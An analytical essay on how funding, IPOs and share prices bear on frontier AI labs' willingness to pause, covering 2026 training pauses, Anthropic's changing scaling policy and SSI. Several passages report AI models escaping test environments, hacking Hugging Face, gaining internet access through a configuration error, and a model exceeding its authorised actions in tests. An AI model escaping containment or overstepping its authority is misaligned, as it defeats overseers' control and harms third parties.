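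Most employees would lose the most money from a pause if it came in the weeks before the annual results. Managers might also hesitate to announce a delay just before a large block of shares becomes available to sell, when extra selling could already be pushing the price down. By autumn 2027, staff who have sold a large part of their holdings should find a pause easier to accept. Anthropic itself may find one harder by then, because its computing bills will rise at about the same time.

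The founders have to wait longer. They can sell up to 29% of their locked shares after the first-quarter results, or in May at the latest. They can sell the rest after the third-quarter results or a year after the prospectus.

After the two early opportunities to sell, most employees can do so only under a plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Anthropic makes many of them wait 60 days between making the plan and selling, twice the usual legal minimum, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic employees, thought this would let executives discuss sensitive information with staff more freely.

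If staff can't sell their shares at short notice, the company could be more cautious, because it could tell more of them about a failed safety test without worrying that they would rush to sell. But staff also couldn't avoid a loss if the news lowered the share price. An employee who has a sale planned for March and learns in February that a model is unsafe has a personal reason to hope that the company doesn't announce the delay until April.

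## What happened to funding when labs slowed down in 2026

If investors believe that the first lab to reach AGI will keep most of the value, news that a lab has stopped training should lower its valuation or make its next funding round harder to fill. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held back some of their work in the second half of 2026. That autumn, OpenAI raised less than it reportedly wanted, while Anthropic sold its shares for more than it had planned. Investors reportedly gave several reasons for hesitating over OpenAI, and none was a pause, but the pauses were short enough for investors to ignore.

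### What stopped, and for how long

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it planned to release.

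These details come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold that day, and OpenAI later said it restarted the run on 28 August. A second reason for caution was that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework, which OpenAI was also rewriting, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

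OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify either. It did estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A lab keeps paying for that extra computing after training resumes, so an investor worried about slower progress might care more about the monitoring than about the two weeks.

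In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models for a second time. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company said the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it began on about 20 September.

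OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it restarted. But the evaluators METR and Redwood Research, who had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

Fewer details are public about the other slowdowns. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said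 in mid-September that his company had delayed a Muse model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

| When | Lab | What stopped | For how long | What continued | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Smaller training runs, evaluations, sales | Securing research systems after the Hugging Face attack; Astra's possible cyber capabilities |
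| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments; external cyber evaluations | Several weeks for the training environments | Sales, and presumably lower-risk training | Improving alignment and security |
| Mentioned 15 September | Meta | Release of a Muse model | Not known | Presumably training and other products | Safety and security |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Sales, and tests of its defences | A research model's access to the internet |
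| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, with no new date reported | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | The model exceeded its authority in tests |

All of these labs kept selling. OpenAI's revenue grew by about half in the third quarter, which included its first pause and nearly all of its second, so investors could not have detected the pauses from its sales figures alone. It released GPT-6 Astra between the two pauses.

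Shelving the release may have cost OpenAI more, because its sales stalled in the autumn, just when GPT-6.1 Astra would have been new. But customers might have liked Astra no better than GPT-6.2, which OpenAI did release, so nobody can tell how much of the lost growth was due to caution.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

Sam Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026 in an interview that Fortune published on 12 September. He said it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public" given "everything happening with safety", and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. He also wanted the company to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

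Safety was probably not OpenAI's only reason for delaying its IPO. Ma points out that the New York Times had reported in June, before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was leaning towards a listing in 2027. Its main consideration then was SpaceX's listing, after which SpaceX's shares rose sharply and quickly fell. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) describes safety concerns as contributing to the decision, which fits the dates better than treating them as the whole cause. If OpenAI already expected a poor price, it had little to lose by giving a more principled reason for waiting.

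Because it postponed its listing, OpenAI had to look for private money to fund itself until 2027. A US listing was also one of the events that would have obliged Amazon to buy $35 billion of OpenAI's shares. OpenAI now won't receive that money until it lists, unless it meets Amazon's secret milestones or Amazon chooses to pay early. The $35 billion is more than twice what OpenAI is known to have raised that autumn. Of the decisions that OpenAI explained by safety in 2026, the postponed listing therefore has the largest visible effect on its funding, but it didn't slow the training of any model.

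### How OpenAI's round shrank

The price that investors were willing to pay for OpenAI hardly changed in the autumn, even though OpenAI reportedly cut its asking price from a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* that investors offered to invest at about $1.2 trillion in mid-September, before the second pause. OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion. In November, after the pause and the shelved release, investors invested at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

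| Date | Funding news | State of the slowdowns |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Altman rules out a 2026 listing | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower development on the same day |
| 15–16 September | Press reports that investors have proposed about $1.2 trillion for OpenAI | OpenAI's first pause has been public for four weeks |
| By 23 October | Press reports that OpenAI has cut its target to $1.25 trillion | Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI discloses this only now |
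| 6 November | OpenAI has received about $11 billion | No training pause known |
| 12 November | CNBC puts the total at $15 billion | No training pause known |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading after it sells them above its price range | Nearly ten weeks since Amodei's call |

The September proposal also came four weeks after OpenAI announced its first pause, and it was about 40% above the March valuation. If that pause frightened investors, they recovered quickly. The comparison is imperfect because the September talks were at an early stage and buyers tend to open low. Growing sales could also have hidden some damage, and without the second pause investors might have raised their offer by more than 4% in seven weeks.

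OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, disputes that there was any cut. In a television interview, she confirmed the $1.25 trillion price but said the higher figure of $1.4 trillion began with a media report and never came from the company, according to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. Her account is hard to reconcile with a Financial Times report that the bank Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Dragoneer had told the bank's wealthy clients that OpenAI was seeking $1.4 trillion.

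OpenAI had trouble raising the $30 billion it sought. It gave investors until 30 October to commit, but by 12 November it had half the amount. In early December it was reportedly still struggling to close the round.

Altman said in mid-November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. OpenAI's own funding round suggests that this wasn't true at every price. At a $1.25 trillion valuation, $15 billion buys only about 1.2% of the company, which had sold a far larger stake in March.

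#### The reasons investors gave

*Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn* (Rai, 2026) summarises the Financial Times' reporting on why investors held back. Technology shares were falling, and investors doubted that so many new data centres could earn a lasting return. Some were tired of funding AI companies after committing large sums in recent years. Others wanted to see how Anthropic priced its shares before they put more into OpenAI. Nairametrics, citing Bloomberg, also attributes the smaller target to concern about infrastructure spending. Neither account mentions a pause, a shelved model or the prospect of regulation.

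The complaint about infrastructure fits poorly with the claim that investors push labs to go faster. An investor who thinks OpenAI is buying too much computing power might welcome slower building. The same investor might still dislike a training pause, because OpenAI would remain bound by the contracts it has signed and might lose some of the sales that pay for them. Investors could therefore want both less spending and faster models.

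Waiting for Anthropic's price is the reason closest to the winner-take-all premise, since investors who did so were treating the two labs as competitors for the same money. They needn't have judged which lab would reach AGI first, though, and may have just wanted a comparable price to help them value the other lab.

The investors' reasons are second-hand and may be incomplete. An investor who wants a lower price has no reason to explain every doubt, and few people would want to be quoted objecting to safety work weeks after a lab's models had attacked other companies. Their silence about the pauses is therefore weak evidence that the pauses didn't matter. But the reasons they did give are enough to explain a small round in a falling market, even if the pauses had no effect.

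Part of OpenAI's funding also didn't depend on investors' current opinions. SoftBank's last $10 billion tranche was due on 1 October, coincidentally the day training resumed, and its published terms contained no condition about training. A lab with funding already committed can pause without first seeking investors' approval.

### Anthropic's listing as a market test

Anthropic's share sale looks like a cleaner test. In September Amodei publicly called for labs to improve their models more slowly. In November Anthropic offered its shares at $70 to $78 and sold them at $83, about 6% above the top of that range. The shares closed just over $97 on their first day, while the main US indexes fell to seven-month lows. Anthropic had also warned buyers in its prospectus that it might give up profit for its mission.

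Fear of a slowdown did not keep these buyers away. But selling above the range doesn't show that Amodei's call cost Anthropic nothing. Anthropic and its bankers set the range in November, two months after the call became public, so the range already included any discount for it. The sale at $83 shows only that demand was stronger than they had expected a few days earlier. Working out whether the call cost Anthropic anything would require knowing what the same investors would have paid on 11 September.

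The closest thing to an earlier price suggests the opposite. The investors who cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion did so in October, several weeks after Amodei's call, when AI shares in general were also falling. Investors could have marked Anthropic down in September if the call had alarmed them.

Investors may not have believed that a slowdown was coming. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, who pointed out that no lab had announced a moratorium on training and said that until the labs did so, "they're not actually slowing down". Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's essay, which would have confirmed Luria's view. If so, the listing tested whether investors mind a chief executive who talks about slowing down. It is still unknown how they would treat one who stopped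 training for six months.

Amodei also asked for everyone to slow down. If all the leading labs do, Anthropic keeps its place in the race, and a shareholder who believes the winning lab will capture nearly all the value loses mostly time. Such a shareholder would expect a heavy loss only if their lab slows down and its rivals don't.

### How suppliers' and partners' shares reacted

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded in September, but many of their suppliers and backers were. Altman and Elon Musk had agreed with Amodei over the weekend, so on Monday 14 September, the first trading day after his essay, investors faced the possibility that several labs would slow down together.

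| Share or index | Move on 14 September |
|---|---|
| SoftBank | Down as much as 13.2% during the day |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | Down 5.9% at the close |
| Nvidia | Down 3.4% at the close |
| S&P 500 | Down 0.5% at the close |
| Dow Jones U.S. Software Index | Up 3.3% at the close |
| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta (cybersecurity) | Up 12% to 14% |

The SoftBank figure comes from The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026), and the two sector indexes come from RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026). The figures for Nvidia and the cybersecurity companies come from dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026).

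The essay's effect that day is hard to isolate because Saudi Arabia had shut an important pipeline, oil was rising and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5% for the first time since 2023, according to The Business Times' *US stocks*. In RTTNews's view, the market as a whole had largely followed the oil price.

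The prospect of slower AI development explains better than oil or interest rates why chipmakers fell while software companies rose. Chipmakers supply the equipment for the race, whereas investors had been selling software stocks for fear that AI companies would take software companies' business. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports a similar split between sectors, with technology down 1.67% and communication services, which includes Alphabet and Meta, up 2.79%. At least part of the day's movement was probably a response to the calls for a slowdown.

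The investors who lost money that day were mainly those holding shares in companies that sell to the labs. Luria expected cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google to benefit from slower progress, because they could stop building data centres and keep earning from the ones they had. All three own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. They might accept a slowdown more readily than Nvidia, which depends on customers buying more chips each year. An analyst at the bank Swissquote was more worried, and asked who would pay for the leases, debts and power contracts if demand grew more slowly than the labs had planned.

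Even Nvidia remained open to funding a lab that wanted to slow down. On the day its shares fell, reports surfaced that it was discussing an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*. Nvidia may have shared the doubts of UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri, who called the debate a considerable new risk for chipmakers but didn't expect a deep slowdown, because the leading labs had only recently begun large new infrastructure investments.

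SoftBank's fall is the closest measure of how investors judged OpenAI's prospects, since it had put about $65 billion into the company, partly with borrowed money. But that weekend Altman had both supported a slowdown and ruled out a listing, which would have made it much easier for SoftBank to sell its OpenAI shares or borrow against them. We can't tell from SoftBank's share price which news hurt it more. Microsoft, another large shareholder in OpenAI, rose 1.6% that morning, but its stake was worth less than a tenth of its own market value, so even a large change in OpenAI's prospects would barely have affected its share price.

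OpenAI's actual pause, a week later, doesn't seem to have done Nvidia lasting harm. Nvidia's shares traded at $211.41 on 14 September and $186.64 on 6 November. Ehsan describes the November price as a fall of 21.4% in a month, which implies a price near $237 in early October. The shares had therefore risen by about 12% over a few weeks in which OpenAI stopped training and shelved a model, and the steep fall came after training had resumed.

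Oracle shows the same pattern. It supplies OpenAI with computing power under one of the largest contracts in the industry. In November it sold new shares at $116 to help pay for the data centres. On 20 November the stock closed at $101.17, down about 22% over 20 trading days, according to ABC Money's *Oracle says OpenAI deal is fully funded after final capital raise* (2026). OpenAI had been training again for seven weeks by then. CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise* reports that investors had been asking how much capital Oracle needed and how much it depended on OpenAI.

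Investors were evidently nervous about whether OpenAI's partners could afford what they had promised to build. An 11-day pause barely affects whether they can, but a pause long enough to hold back OpenAI's revenue would make investors much more nervous. The muted response to the 2026 pauses gives little idea of how they would react to one that long.

### What a proper test would need

Economists usually answer this kind of question with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, use that to predict its move on the day of the news, and treat the difference between the actual and predicted moves as the effect of the news. Suppose Nvidia usually moves twice as much as the S&P 500. The index fell by about 0.5% on 14 September, so Nvidia should have fallen by about 1%. It fell by 3.4%, which leaves 2.4 points to attribute to the AI news. If Nvidia often moves by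 2% for reasons nobody can identify, a gap of that size isn't remarkable on its own.

The effect of a short pause on share prices is much harder to detect. In the earlier example, a month's pause cost shareholders $90 billion out of $2.25 trillion, or 4%. Proportionally, an 11-day pause would cost them about 1.5%. If a listed partner owes a fifth of its value to the lab, its shares should fall by about 0.3%. With unexplained daily movements of 2%, a researcher would need about 180 such pauses to distinguish that effect from chance with the usual degree of confidence. The labs had about five pauses and delays in 2026, of different kinds, so investors' reaction would have been undetectable even if they fully believed the winner-take-all premise.

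The timing of OpenAI's disclosures also makes an event study difficult, because the method depends on knowing when investors learned the news. OpenAI announced its two-week August pause after it had ended, and disclosed the October restart three weeks late. Investors negotiating with the company in the meantime may have heard privately before the public did, so a study of the funding round would have to establish what OpenAI told each investor, what each one then offered, and why some declined.

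Pauses also come with other news. OpenAI's August announcement gave investors the bad news that it had lost control of some of its models and the good news that Astra might be extraordinarily capable. An unchanged share price could reflect two large effects that cancel out. The ideal test would be a pause that reveals nothing about the model, such as a regulator's fixed waiting period.

Labs also choose when to pause, and presumably do so when pausing will do them little harm. OpenAI had raised $122 billion a few months before its August pause, and Anthropic was holding back some of its own work at about the same time, so neither lost much ground to the other. Labs never made the pauses that would have hurt them most, so no study of announced pauses can include them.

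Anthropic's listing allows a better test of the winner-take-all premise. If the premise is right and OpenAI again stops training on its own, Anthropic's shares should rise because its chance of finishing first has improved. They should fall if investors take the pause as a sign that the technology is dangerous or that regulators will stop every lab. Anthropic's shares are too volatile for one short pause to be informative, but a pause of several months by a single lab should have a detectable effect on the price.

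## Whether safety-focused labs stay cautious after raising capital

In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy promising to stop training, for a long time if necessary, whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, with very few exceptions. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay published in June 2026, points out that Anthropic withdrew the promise that February, the same month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The timing alone doesn't prove much, because Anthropic raised money so often that almost any change of policy would have fallen close to a funding round.

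### The argument for a cautious lab at the frontier

People who worry about AI and still want to build it usually rely on four claims:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not cautious people build it.
2. Influence over how it turns out requires a lab at or near the frontier.
3. Staying at the frontier requires a great deal of capital.
4. A lab can take the capital and keep its caution.

Amodei argued in his September 2026 essay that not building AI could be a choice that "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", as quoted in The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker*. But every well-funded lab also helps AI arrive sooner, because it bids for chips and researchers and its releases push rivals to respond. Anthropic's defenders can reply that OpenAI and Google would have carried on without it. That answer was strong when Anthropic was small, but it is weaker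 now that Anthropic and OpenAI take turns in the lead.

Amodei also hopes that Anthropic's size will help him influence the industry's direction, according to Big Technology. The best evidence that this works is Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar policies, and that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require labs to publish theirs.

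But the idea came partly from outside the frontier labs. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, recounts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he developed and pitched it with the nonprofit METR in 2023, before he joined Anthropic full-time. Outsiders can evidently shape what labs do. The reply is that Anthropic made METR's proposal work. Karnofsky describes how many departments had to cooperate before Claude became hard to "jailbreak", or trick into giving forbidden answers, and nobody could have learned that from outside.

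The claim about capital is the least disputed. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, expects the companies advancing the frontier to keep needing capital and considers the public markets well suited to providing it. Dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the newest models, so safety researchers have reason to study those models even though the ones anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only about four months. That is a long time if someone is already misusing those abilities. A better objection is that some safety work requires only access to a frontier model. METR and Redwood Research, for example, examined OpenAI's systems in 2026 without training any frontier model themselves.

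The claim that a lab can keep its caution matters most, because the other claims are much weaker without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that four labs are equally likely to finish first and that each would run a 20% risk of disaster if it did. If a fifth lab joins with the same chance of winning but a risk of only 10%, the overall risk falls from 20% to 18%.

That gain disappears if the newcomer makes its rivals hurry enough to raise their risk to 22.5%. If the newcomer's own risk also rises to 18% once it has investors to satisfy, the gain disappears when its rivals' risk reaches just 20.5%. The newcomer helps most if its rivals copy its caution. If their risk falls to 18% and the newcomer's stays at 10%, the overall risk is 16.4%.

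### What Anthropic first said about the frontier

In March 2023 Anthropic said in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but didn't release it until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

In spring 2023, Anthropic told investors it planned to build a model ten times more capable than the best then available. In March 2024, it advertised Claude 3 as better than its rivals on most common benchmarks.

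Some critics recall Anthropic promising not to advance the frontier. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one describes confronting employees about what he saw as a broken promise, and another says that Amodei told early investors the company wouldn't advance the frontier. Many employees denied that Anthropic had broken any such promise. In its written statement from 2023, Anthropic expressed reluctance but made no promise, and it abandoned that reluctance within about a year. ChatGPT had set off a commercial race in the meantime, so holding a model back probably gained less time than it had in 2022.

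### The promise to pause

According to the first of those critics, employees told him more than a dozen times that the 2023 policy was different, and that it bound them to the mast. (The image comes from Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he couldn't steer towards the sirens.)

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) divided models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards, and committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet them. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* claims that the policy only implied a pause and never promised one. That description fits the blog post announcing the policy, but the policy itself uses the word "commit". A footnote adds that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

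Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly, and its board could amend them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. From October 2024, it could also lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

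The changes that bear most on stopping are these:

| Version | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind | New risks could emerge quickly, and the promise would push staff to prepare |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The promise stays; the longest gap between full evaluations grows from three months to six | Frequent deadlines crowded out thorough testing |
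| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define the next level's tests before it builds models at the current level | Dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threat came from misuse by large numbers of users |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic drops the promise to pause whatever its rivals do | Pausing alone could leave the least careful labs setting the pace |

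Anthropic made two of the smaller changes just before the rules would have started to constrain it. In March 2025, it dropped the promise about the next level's tests. In May, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it had to protect against, and it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards that same month. Karnofsky thinks that protecting the models from such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. He may well be right about the engineering, but the original policy was supposed to make training wait for security, and Anthropic relaxed the security requirement instead.

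*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that SaferAI, which grades labs' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score twice. The score fell from 2.2 to 1.9 because version 2.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced measurable thresholds with qualitative ones, and to 1.7 a year later.

The policy also made Anthropic more careful in at least one expensive way. The company applied the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that its model's biological knowledge was harmless, whereas a company looking only for excuses would have waited for proof of danger. More than nine months later, after paying for a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

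In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but that commitment ended nine months later.

### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one lab paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's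 *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic gave further reasons in the accompanying post. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results hadn't persuaded governments or rivals to act. Politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. One company alone might also be unable to meet the highest requirements. The research organisation RAND had judged that security able to withstand the most capable states was "currently not possible".

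*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, identifies another justification besides the problem of rivals, which is that the old rules created bad incentives. If declaring a model dangerous would force the company to stop, the people assessing it are under pressure to find that it isn't dangerous. Karnofsky reports that this kind of pressure affected risk assessment at Anthropic. However, pressure on internal assessors is also a reason to keep the pause and let outsiders do the assessing. Version 3.0 adds outside review, but only in some circumstances.

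Karnofsky's account also explains why Anthropic dropped the promise when it did. The company had begun to expect that it would have to keep it. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of building models within two years that would need protection from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky didn't believe Anthropic could provide that protection so quickly except by pausing, "potentially for years", or by slowing down almost as much.

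It is harder to establish whether money influenced the decision. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year, so he started when Anthropic was worth roughly a sixth as much. He doesn't mention investors among his reasons, but he describes his aim as "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain", because he fears that burdensome rules with small benefits would turn people against safety work. His wife is Daniela Amodei, and a commenter complained that hardly anyone had pointed out the financial conflict of interest. Readers can check at least some of his reasons for themselves, because RAND's assessment is public.

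Other critics object to the broken promise more than to the new policy. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned several commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. One commenter wrote that people had made career decisions based on the old policy. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this but that he had seen few specifics. He also said that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal of such policies, which he had hoped would lead to regulation. That is consistent with what he wrote in 2023, but the critic says employees told him something different.

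A more basic objection is that a unilateral pause might achieve more than Anthropic assumes. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that a pause by a leading lab would alarm governments. It cites the reaction to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. Afterwards, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute.

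Karnofsky expects a long period in which Anthropic can't show that its models are safe or convince others that they are dangerous, and he thinks a pause during that time would look like crying wolf. The reaction to Mythos doesn't show whether he is right, because officials were responding to a demonstrated ability to break into computers, and Anthropic hadn't stopped training. He accepts that pausing alone might one day be the best option, but he doesn't want the company to commit to it in advance.

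### When rivals' conduct changes a lab's safeguards

Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

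These rules don't require Anthropic to wait in a close race against at least one careless rival, which is also the dangerous case in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The lead changed hands twice in about three months in late 2026, so Anthropic would have found it hard to show that it was clearly ahead and probably had no duty to delay under its competitor rules.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written rivals into their own safety frameworks, in versions published in 2025:

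| Framework | What rivals have to do | What the lab has to do before relaxing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protections | No comparable list of steps; Google treats some measures as recommendations to the whole industry |
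| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Stay close behind, with at least one lacking strong safeguards | Nothing, since the duty to delay doesn't apply; Anthropic still owes its own planned safeguards and a published account of how far they fall short |

OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of the three on paper, because outsiders could partly check its conditions. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, so the wording may have changed since. Google's clause is the loosest, since it says only that Google's adoption of the protocols may depend on what others do.

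The clauses can also trigger one another, so that the least careful lab loosens the other labs' safety commitments even though every lab follows its own published rules. Suppose one lab releases a powerful model with almost no protection. OpenAI may lower its safeguards to a level still above that lab's. Google can then point to two competitors with weaker protections. Anthropic no longer has to match its competitors, because they don't all have strong measures.

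The same clauses could make a joint slowdown easier if the labs could verify one another's safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other labs near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner", as quoted by Lawfare. According to Mowshowitz, the S-1 takes a similar position. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for anyone else, but its other proposals for slowing development depend on the rest of the industry.

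### What Anthropic did, and what Amodei promised investors

Anthropic no longer promises to slow down without its rivals, but it has done so. It disclosed in its S-1 that it had paused training of a next-generation flagship model for more than a month over security concerns, The Straits Times reported. In June 2026, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cited a prediction market that put the chance of Anthropic ever pausing at about 2%. Whether the disclosed pause would count depends on the market's terms. Still, the pause suggests that the company's written commitments are a poor guide to its behaviour, since it did more than they required.

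Delaying Mythos may have hurt Anthropic more. Amodei said in October that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by initially limiting the model to people defending computer systems. In June, less than three months after restricting Mythos, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with extra safeguards.

Investors don't seem to have minded that Anthropic withheld Mythos. The company's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in late May, and it was withholding the model for the last part of that period. Its sales were growing extremely fast, which probably explains most of the rise. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis noted that the founders and the Trust agreed on delaying Mythos at a moment "when they felt they were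 leading the pack". Version 3.0 also calls for the company to wait in that situation, so the episode gives little idea of what Anthropic would do if it were behind its competitors.

On 19 November, the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" and that they would stay under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times. Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* reported that he also hoped Anthropic's commercial success would start a "race to the top" in which every lab builds safely.

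The speech and the written policy conflict in a close race. If Anthropic can't yet make a strong argument that a new model is safe, and a careless competitor is a month behind, then on a plain reading of the speech, Anthropic waits as long as it takes. Under version 3.0 of the policy, it may go ahead on the grounds that waiting would hand the lead to someone worse. Amodei might say that this isn't bending to business pressure, because the purpose is to keep a safer lab in front. But an outsider would find that hard to verify, because a lab protecting its market share would make the same decision and could give the same explanation.

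Evidence supports him on political pressure. Refusing the Pentagon's terms cost Anthropic a $200 million contract, and the company told a court that the dispute put billions of dollars of revenue at risk. On business pressure, he argued that the listing left the company financially stronger and so more able to do the right thing. That argument is reasonable while the company's reserves can cover a pause, but less so once its larger computing bills fall due.

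Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told NPR that a safety decision that hurt profits would affect the share price, giving investors reason to press the company. NPR reported that dissolving the Trust would require the agreement of all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders.

### Safe Superintelligence and the lab without customers

When Ilya Sutskever and his co-founders announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, they said its only goal and product would be a safe superintelligence. The company would have nothing to sell in the meantime, and they said its business model would protect its work from short-term commercial pressures. They also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

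SSI's design does remove several of the pressures that Anthropic and OpenAI face. It has had no customers who might leave for a better model, no quarterly sales to report and no known computing contracts on the scale of its larger rivals'. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. If it paused for six months, it would still have to pay salaries and rent, and it would lose whatever ground its competitors gained.

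But the main risk for shareholders in a lab like this is falling behind. As in the earlier example of a month's pause, shareholders of a lab with no other business need a larger cut in the chance of disaster to justify waiting than shareholders of a lab with other businesses do. If another lab reaches superintelligence first and the winner takes nearly everything, SSI's investors may be left with a research team that a larger company might hire.

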